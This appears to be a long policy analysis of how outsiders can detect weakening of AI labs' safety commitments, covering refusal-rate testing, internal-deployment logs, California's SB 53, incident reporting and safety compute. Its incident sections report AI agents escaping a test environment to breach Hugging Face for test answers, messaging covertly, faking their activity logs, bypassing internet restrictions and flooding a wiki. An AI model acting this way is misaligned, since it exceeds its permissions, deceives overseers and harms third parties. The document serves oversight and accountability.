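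Outsiders can already run a simple version of the behavior test. Suppose a reviewer sends a model 200 borderline requests in March, and it refuses 180. In June, the model offered under the same name refuses 150 of them. If the answers vary independently, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two rates by about 4 percentage points, so a fall of 15 points almost certainly reflects a real change. A fall to 174 refusals could easily be chance. After a large fall, the reviewer can ask the lab what changed, because the test can't show whether it was the model, the filter or the hidden instructions. The test also can't show whether the old refusals were sensible.

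The reviewer should use the same service both times, because the same model can behave differently on different services. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The reviewer should also read the terms of service first, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have broader bans on competing products that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

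### Models in use inside the lab

Labs use their newest models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. A model that was misaligned, or that an attacker had tampered with, could insert flaws into software or corrupt its successor's training. Some employees worry about unreleased models for reasons like these.

California does not require a public report on a model that its developer uses only internally. The duty to publish begins when a developer deploys a model, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as making it available to a third party. A large developer must still explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of that risk. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule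 that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. Developers submit it through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

The public can see the framework but not the summaries, which, like incident reports, are exempt from the public records law. The state's yearly report on incidents doesn't have to mention the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosures.

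Some models may fall outside these duties because their training, including any later fine-tuning, stays below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has published system cards for such models anyway, but if it stopped, it might break only a voluntary promise.

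*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same week, charts how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. 机器之心 reports that the chart includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the latest is markedly more capable than anything Anthropic has released. The chart is a rare disclosure about unreleased models and shows roughly how capable they are, but not when staff began using them or what tests came first.

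Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a regular report on capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It would cover every model that does sensitive work within the lab, even if customers can use it too. A lab would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of these models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in system cards, because a card appears only when a lab releases a model and would miss much of the research in between. They give priority to four items:

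- which worrying behaviors the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

The share of changes that a human reviews would be the most useful disclosure for detecting hollowing. If it fell from 80% to 30% in a year, readers would know that human oversight had shrunk, but not whether automated review had made up for it. A description of safeguards, by contrast, could stay the same every quarter while the staff who carried them out left. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports.

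Labs have begun to publish some of this voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Google's April framework requires an internal review before a model that has reached certain capability levels is put to "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research, but the review is not public.

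### A log with five fields

A short log for each version of a model would help with all three gaps. It needs to list the model's identifier, the date of first internal use, the date the lab finished the required tests, the release date, and the date and nature of any later change. "First internal use" should mean the first day anyone outside the testing team used the model for real work, since testing is also a kind of use.

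Suppose a lab's framework promises, "We will finish our cyberattack tests before staff use a model in their work and before we release it or any updated version." The lab keeps the following log.

| Field | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| **Model identifier** | K1-a | K1-b |
| **First internal use** | March 3 | May 11 |
| **Required tests finished** | March 17 | May 28 |
| **Release** | April 2 | May 20 |
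| **Later changes** | New filter, April 20 | None |

The lab publishes a card for K1-a on April 2 and accurately reports that the model passed every test before release, so a reader of the card would find nothing wrong. The log shows that staff had used K1-a for 14 days before the lab finished testing it, which breaks the promise. The lab broke the promise twice more with K1-b, which staff used for 17 days and customers for 8 before testing was complete. Readers can find all three breaches in the log without understanding the tests or knowing their results.

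Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running, but gave this lower priority than what the models do and how labs monitor them. That ranking is reasonable for judging how dangerous internal use is, but the start date is more useful for detecting a breach because a reader can compare it directly with the lab's promise.

The log can't show whether the tests were any good, and a lab could enter false dates. To make later tampering detectable, the lab could add a random string to each confidential entry and publish a hash of the two on the day it writes the entry. The string keeps anyone from working out the contents by trying every possible date. When the lab releases the entry and the string, anyone can check that neither has changed. Only an employee or an inspector could tell whether the original date was true.

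### What labs have reason to keep secret

Charnock and colleagues describe several reasons for secrecy. Competitors can use details of an internal model to work out a lab's research strategy and learn about a new training run long before release. News that a lab has moved computing power into internal research could push rivals to do the same. A description of monitoring systems could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Labs may also fear embarrassment, and a lab that must publish whatever it finds may look less closely at its own practices.

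Competition and security concerns justify withholding some details, at least for a time. Embarrassment is a much weaker reason, because the facts that would embarrass a lab are often the ones that would reveal drift. SB 53 does not include protecting a lab's reputation among its grounds for redaction, and it requires the lab to keep the unredacted text for five years.

Most of the log is less sensitive than the information in Charnock and colleagues' longer list, and labs could divide it as follows.

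| Field | Could be public | Could be confidential |
|---|---|---|
| **Model identifier** | A neutral code, linked to the product name at release | The link before release, and how the model relates to others |
| **First internal use** | The date, once the model is released | The date before release, and the tasks involved |
| **Tests finished** | The date, in the system card | Dates for unreleased models |
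| **Release** | The date | Nothing |
| **Later changes** | The date and the part that changed | Details that would help someone evade a filter |

Labs could attach the confidential fields to the summaries they already send to California, and officials could then check the order of the dates without waiting for a release. For the public to see the dates of a model that is never released, the lab would have to publish them after a fixed delay, perhaps a year. Anthropic disclosed the existence of its November model within weeks, so a year should be long enough to protect most commercial secrets.

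## What incident reports show and miss

A lab chooses which tests to run for a system card and when to publish the results, but it can't control when a safeguard fails. An incident can therefore show whether a promised safeguard was switched on, whether it worked and how the lab's staff reacted. Outsiders learn this only if someone publishes an account.

### From event to public report

An event must go through four steps before the public can read about it. Someone must notice it (detection) and judge it serious (classification). The lab must then tell the authorities or the people affected (reporting), and someone must publish an account (publication). If events are missed or withheld at any of these steps, a careless lab can have as few published incidents as a careful one.

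Incident reports can miss events that go unnoticed for months. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier that year without being detected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. Two of the companies did not know about the hacks until Anthropic told them. An incident log kept in good faith before that review would have included none of the three cases.

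At other times staff see the event but misjudge it. On June 27, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity during a test, and responders traced it to AI agents communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

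Whether a lab reports an event depends partly on what it has promised to report. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published compliance frameworks that cover incident response.

An event can also pass through the first steps and still stay private. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

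Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers pressured anyone, but did not say when it learned of the episode. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

That argument is a fair defense against a charge of breach, since a lab can't break a promise it never made. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define such standards and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*. In November, OpenAI published a page on managing frontier risk, with a section on incident response and disclosure that a reviewer can use as a baseline.

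### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26 with a longer technical report.

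| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| **June 27** | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| **July 5** | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| **July 11** | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
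| **July 16** | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| **July 19** | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| **July 20** | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| **July 21** | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the incident to its model, KQED reports. When Hugging Face went public, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

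It is harder to say when OpenAI "knew", because different people knew different things. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the messages between agents or did not grasp their significance, although another team had seen some of them in May. How quickly OpenAI detected the problem also depends on the starting point. The agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and a team saw such activity at most a few days later, but staff did not pass the early evidence to the people who could act on it. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after May 26 and 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

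This is informative because OpenAI had already told the Future of Life Institute, in answers to its survey, that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. In August it acknowledged "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". That shows a gap between description and practice, but not necessarily drift, because the procedures may never have worked well. To show that they had deteriorated, an outsider would need an earlier incident that OpenAI had escalated properly.

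The first public account was much less complete than the later one. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. Both statements fit the timeline, but the post omitted the sighting in May, the alert in June and the incident on July 5. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and its investigators may not yet have connected these events. Still, someone who read only the July post would have concluded that OpenAI had no warning. Reviewers should therefore compare successive accounts of an incident, as they would versions of a safety framework.

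OpenAI went public quickly, within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face had already published its own account and was investigating. OpenAI therefore had little to gain from staying silent and a good chance of being exposed if it did. The wiki episode is a better test of its openness because no victim had announced it.

OpenAI also brought in two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, their investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. That period leaves out the sighting in May and the alert on July 19, so their report can't settle what OpenAI knew or when.

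### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", a term it defines in four ways. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that three of the four require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

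| Condition | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used deceptive techniques** against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed their restrictions to get hold of the answers | They may simply have tried every available way to solve the task |
| **The evaluation was not designed to elicit this behavior** | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking in isolation, not to cause an attack on a real company | OpenAI had asked the models to hack |
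| **The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk** | Highly capable models escaped their developer's control | There was no injury and little financial harm |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that it is far from clear whether the law covers the incident.

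California's officials were more definite. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. In the quoted remarks, neither of them said which condition the incident failed to meet.

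Evidence published after the hearing weakens one possible reason for the officials' judgment. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR's August 26 report described agents faking parts of their own activity logs. That is much closer to deception, although the logs would not show whether the risk was catastrophic. The officials had good reason to revisit their judgment, or at least to explain which condition they based it on.

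The public would have learned little from a mandatory report in this case, because the short reports that SB 53 requires are confidential. OpenAI's voluntary post was public and contained more detail. The law would matter more when no outsider has noticed the event, but only if it covered events of this kind.

With the threshold this high, an absence of reports tells us almost nothing about drift. A lab could go a year without a reportable incident whether its containment was excellent or had become lax. The yearly summary that California starts publishing in 2027 will have the same limitation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI itself has asked the state to require monitoring of models during development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks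 for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### Did a model reach the Critical threshold?

An incident can also test a commitment that depends on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Either capability triggers OpenAI's promise to halt development until it has specified stronger protections.

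| Part of the definition | Known facts | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| **First route: zero-days of all severity levels** | The models exploited several zero-days | Unclear, because they may not have included the most severe kinds |
| **First route: many well-protected critical systems** | The models broke into Hugging Face, parts of OpenAI's own network and a few outside accounts | Doubtful |
| **Second route: a new attack, carried out from start to finish** | The attack lasted days and used newly discovered flaws | Probably |
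| **Second route: only a general goal** | OpenAI asked the models to solve test problems, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face | Yes |
| **Second route: well-protected targets** | OpenAI had tried to isolate the test environment, and Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team | Arguable |

Several experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said that on a plain reading, it did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

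Johnson also conceded that the wording leaves room for dispute. It is unclear whether the zero-days in this attack cover "all severity levels", and OpenAI might require, for example, that a model take deep control of an operating system. But this ambiguity affects only the first route, because the second does not mention severity. The framework also gives attacks that use new zero-days as an example of "novel" operations. The experts' case is therefore stronger on the second route, where the main doubt is whether the targets were well protected.

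OpenAI could also argue for a lower rating because the definition describes what *a model* can do, whereas hundreds of agents took part in this attack. It wrote in August that by sharing discoveries, the agents might have achieved far more than any one of them could alone. That is a reasonable point about measurement but a weak reason for a lower rating, because a lab, or anyone who stole the model, could run many copies at once.

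OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On July 28, OpenAI said it would take the matter to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework after the review was complete. On August 7, it wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. On September 1, it said Astra, which had no part in the incident, was the first model it was designating as Critical.

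It follows that OpenAI had not designated the unreleased model that drove the attack as Critical. The company's August 26 summary doesn't give the model's rating or explain why it fell below that level. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models "irrespective of deployment plans", so they would apply even if OpenAI never meant to release the model. OpenAI treated Astra cautiously because it could not rule out the Critical level, but it has not explained how it ruled out that level for a model that had just broken into another company.

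OpenAI may nevertheless have done much of what the promise required. By July 28 it had deactivated the internal model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. But it described these steps as a response to the incident, not as a halt under the framework, so readers can't tell what had to happen before work could resume. A reviewer should mark the rating "absent" and the promise to halt "not observable", but would need more evidence to call either a breach.

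In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that a safeguard was unnecessary without long-range autonomy. That argument would be hard to repeat for the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, which went on for days without human direction. OpenAI might instead argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", and the outcome would again depend on a term that only OpenAI has applied.

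### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

In the months after the incident, OpenAI disclosed several pauses. Some involved *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|
| **Before July 20** | Staff access to a model trained for long tasks, after failures that its tests had missed |
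| **Two weeks after the incident** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| **From August 7** | Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| **Until August 28** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| **September 20 to October 1** | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, beginning with a single training run |

The earliest of these appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports the two-week pause but doesn't give its start and end dates. The phrase "intended for deployment" excludes research models like the one that drove the attack. OpenAI also temporarily shut down some other research work, so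 it may have paused training on research models too, but an outsider can't confirm this from the description.

The pauses are still some evidence against drift, because a lab that no longer cared about safety would be less likely to accept what OpenAI called "great cost and delays" to its research. But a lab that feared new laws or another embarrassing attack would also pause. The pauses would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published their dates and the share of computing power that stood idle.

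The new safeguards are more useful as baselines. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and internal use, but not of the models in these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders have to justify continuing, but a person or system still has to decide which alerts are the most serious.

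OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim is somewhat less convincing because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behavior. Another incident soon followed, and it is a fairer test because it was new.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and published an account on September 25. The company wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions*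 (2026). In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

The September agent did far less than the July ones, so the two response times are not strictly comparable. But OpenAI's monitoring caught the event, and the company published its account without waiting for a victim or journalist to reveal it. An outsider who worried in July that OpenAI had stopped watching its models closely should now think that somewhat less likely.

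### Under-reporting in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals and airlines have collected incident reports for decades, and their experience suggests that most incidents go unreported. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services asked hospitals whether their reporting systems contained cases of harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' medical records. The systems had captured only about 14% of those cases.

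The main reason events went unreported was that staff did not think they should report them, which was the case for about 62% of all the events. These nurses and doctors mostly had a narrower idea of what counts as an incident than the investigators did, though fear and laziness could explain some under-reporting. OpenAI's staff seem to have made a similar judgment about what to report on June 27. AI labs have an advantage over hospitals because their systems can record nearly everything a model does, so they can search old records for events that nobody reported at the time.

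A hospital unit that reports more mistakes may also be safer. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected medication errors in those with better leadership and working relationships, the opposite of what she expected. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to talk about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them for fear of blame. The sample is very small, but it shows why a count of reports can't rank organizations by safety.

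American aviation tries to reduce people's fear of reporting problems. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA warns against using the number of reports in its database to measure how often a problem occurs.

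A rising count can also mean that more incidents are happening. Between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, recorded errors in which American air traffic controllers let aircraft get too close together rose by 53%. The Federal Aviation Administration attributed the rise to a new program that let controllers report mistakes without punishment. But in 2013 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that part of the increase was real. Errors had also risen at centers where software had detected them automatically for years, and controllers' greater willingness to report could not explain that rise.

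### When reports double and incidents fall

The inspector general's reasoning also applies to AI labs. In a hypothetical example, a lab improves its monitoring and encourages staff to report what they find.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test runs** | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| **Incidents that happened** | 200 | 120 |
| **Incidents the lab detected** | 50 (25%) | 60 (50%) |
| **Incidents the lab reported** | 20 (40% of those detected) | 40 (67% of those detected) |
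| **Reports per million runs** | 20 | 27 |
| **Incidents per million runs** | 200 | 80 |

Reports double while incidents fall by 40%. Dividing by the number of runs does not solve the problem, because reports per million runs also rise, even though the true incident rate has fallen by 60%. Both measures are misleading because the lab now catches and reports a larger share of incidents.

To correct for this, the lab can run its new monitor over the records from Year 1. If the monitor catches half of the incidents there too, it finds 100, compared with 60 in Year 2. That 40% fall matches the actual fall in incidents. The lab still doesn't know the total number of incidents, but it can see the trend because it used the same monitor for both years.

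A fall in reports can also be misleading. Suppose the lab cuts its monitoring in Year 3, when 150 incidents happen. It detects 30 of them (20%) and reports 20 of those (two-thirds). Reports have halved since Year 2, which the lab could present as progress, even though incidents have risen by 25% and its monitoring has weakened.

### The fields that would reveal drift

A count of incidents is therefore poor evidence by itself, but a few details about each incident would make it much more useful. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a good report on the Hugging Face incident should answer, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether similar events had happened before. The table adds three other details and shows what OpenAI and others had disclosed by the end of August.

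| Field | What it can reveal | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Near misses** | Whether the lab ignored earlier warnings | The sighting in May, the alert in June and the incident on July 5 |
| **Time to detection** | Whether monitoring is getting weaker | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert |
| **Who detected it** | Whether the lab's own monitoring works | Hugging Face |
| **Safeguard that failed** | Which promise to check | Isolation of the test environment, monitoring that did not cover these tests, and escalation |
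| **Commitment it served** | Whether the lab did what it had promised | None named in OpenAI's summary |
| **Exposure** | How often incidents happen for a given amount of use | 898 test problems, but no total number of runs |

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can show a trend sooner. SB 53 largely leaves them out.

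A report should give separate dates for the start of the event, the first sighting, the escalation and the response, instead of a single time to detection. For the Hugging Face incident, that single figure could have been a few days, 8 days or 54 days, and a lab could choose the most flattering one.

If outsiders keep finding a lab's incidents before the lab does, its monitoring probably has a gap. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among new findings about models trying to compromise outside systems. Readers can't tell how common such behavior is without knowing how much testing produced those 19 actions. By contrast, Anthropic's three incidents in more than 141,000 runs give a rate of about 2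 per 100,000. This rate is rough, because one run may last seconds and another days, but it can be compared with next year's.

The most useful item in an incident report for detecting drift is the commitment that the failed safeguard was meant to fulfill, but labs seldom include it. OpenAI's account of the September incident came close by identifying a false assumption in the safety case. If a lab also cited the relevant sentence of its framework, readers could distinguish drift, where the lab stopped keeping its commitment, from a commitment that was kept but inadequate, which calls for a better framework.

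The EU's code already requires signatories to give regulators some of this information. The Future of Life Institute lists the timeline, chain of events, root cause and corrective actions among the required contents, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. Its list does not include exposure or the broken commitment.

Labs that report incidents voluntarily invite extra scrutiny, as Arnold and Llerena point out. If outsiders treat every incident report as evidence of drift, labs will learn to report less, which is the problem NASA's system was designed to avoid. A reviewer can reduce this effect by crediting labs that find a near miss quickly and disclose it unprompted, and by judging labs most harshly for incidents they knew about but left for someone else to reveal.

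## What employees and outside assessors can confirm

Outsiders usually learn of hollowing from employees, and sometimes from outside assessors given access by the lab. Published documents rarely reveal it, because labs seldom report how many people or how much computing power and time they devote to safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Safety researchers need compute, or computing power, for experiments, and product teams want it too. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

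Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a public reply to Leike, its chief executive and its president wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and they put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

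The promise was worded loosely enough to give OpenAI a lot of discretion. One source told Kahn that the team never found out whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. In the first year, the team could have expected 20 units on the first reading, 5 on the second and perhaps 1 on the third. If the team received 2, OpenAI broke its promise on the first two readings but not on the third, and nobody could have proved a breach of the third until 2027.

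The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If its total supply grew from 100 units to 400, the promised 20 units would be 5% of the new total. OpenAI had also promised the compute to "the effort", so it could argue that other teams' safety research counted.

A reviewer with only OpenAI's publications would have to mark this promise "not observable". Kahn's sources make a breach likely if the promise is read as spreading the compute evenly. They were anonymous, and some may have resented the company, but they were probably not all repeating the same story. Most said the shortage grew worse after Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start but agreed that the team never got near 20%. If that source is right, OpenAI never began to keep the promise, which is a breach but not a gradual decline.

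Staff numbers are just as hard to interpret. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as a person) had left. According to Piedmont Exedra, former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell testified in court in May 2026 that the company told her in late 2024 that it would dissolve its AGI Readiness Team. But OpenAI offered people on the dissolved teams a chance to find other jobs there, and it had reassigned the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team. Outsiders can't tell how many of these people continued to do safety work elsewhere in the company.

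### What a usable figure would need

Labs now publish a few figures about resources, but readers can't compare them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports an estimate Anthropic published in September 2026. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* reports a figure OpenAI gave a month earlier for its new monitoring.

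| | OpenAI's 2023 promise | OpenAI's monitoring | Anthropic's safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Figure** | 20% | About 20% | About 6% |
| **What it counts** | Research on controlling superhuman AI | Extra compute for safety monitoring | Safety work |
| **Share of what** | Compute secured by July 2023 | The work that OpenAI monitors | Compute for AI research and development |
| **Period** | Four years | From August 2026 | July 13 to 20, 2026 |

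The 6% and 20% figures are percentages of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI now uses three times as much compute for safety as Anthropic. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 units of compute. The first uses 600 units for research and development and 6% of that, or 36 units, for safety. The second monitors work that takes 200 units, and the monitoring adds 20%, or 40 units. The two labs use almost the same amount, and neither figure covers everything a lab might call safety.

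A usable figure for a lab's safety share needs a stated *denominator*, the total that the percentage refers to, and a fixed definition of safety work. Without a fixed definition, a lab could raise the figure by relabeling research that also has commercial value. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

People who want governments or labs to slow AI development have worked on a very similar problem, which is how to measure the compute a lab spends on making models more capable when the lab would have a reason to call that work something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that should still work when companies reframe their projects. The definition errs toward counting harmless projects as capabilities research rather than missing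 ones that speed up progress. A definition of safety work could be similarly cautious by excluding any project that a lab would probably have done for commercial reasons. This would exclude some real safety research, but it would make the trend harder to fake.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that labs log every job on their chips, recording the type of work, the model, the kind of chip and the hours used. Each lab would publish totals from its log, adjusted because an hour on a new chip provides more computing than an hour on an old one. The paper argues that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a big slowdown, but if the error is in percentage points of all compute, it is as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

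Finally, readers need a time series. A single week in July can't show a trend, and a large experiment that happened to finish on July 12 would have lowered the figure. The lab should publish amounts as well as shares. If safety falls from 6% of 100 units to 4% of 200, its share has dropped by a third while the amount has risen from 6 units to 8. Whether that is hollowing depends on what the lab promised. A lab that promised to keep safety work in step with its models' abilities would find the smaller share harder to justify than one that promised a fixed amount.

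Testing time is easier to define. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it counts an evaluation of more than 20 business days as long. If every system card gave the dates when outside testers received the model and finished their work, readers could compare testing time across releases without any dispute over what counts as safety.

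### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more cases than the SEC did. The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of all fraud is exposed by employees.

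Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Employees exposed about 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, an employee who reports fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers. Without a reward, few people have much to gain from speaking up, and about four in five of the employees identified by name in the study were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed.

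AI labs' employees may have even more to lose because much of their pay can be in company shares. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit documents. Even so, former employees' silence before May 2024 was not reliable evidence that they were satisfied.

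### What SB 53 protects

California already protected employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a manager or a public agency, but this was of little use for safety promises while they were voluntary. SB 53 turned some of those promises into legal duties, so an employee of a large developer is now protected when reporting that the company is not following its framework, has changed it without a justification, or has published a misleading statement about it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, but doesn't have to be right.

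| Person | What they can report with legal protection |
|---|---|
| **Any employee** | A suspected violation of law, including SB 53 |
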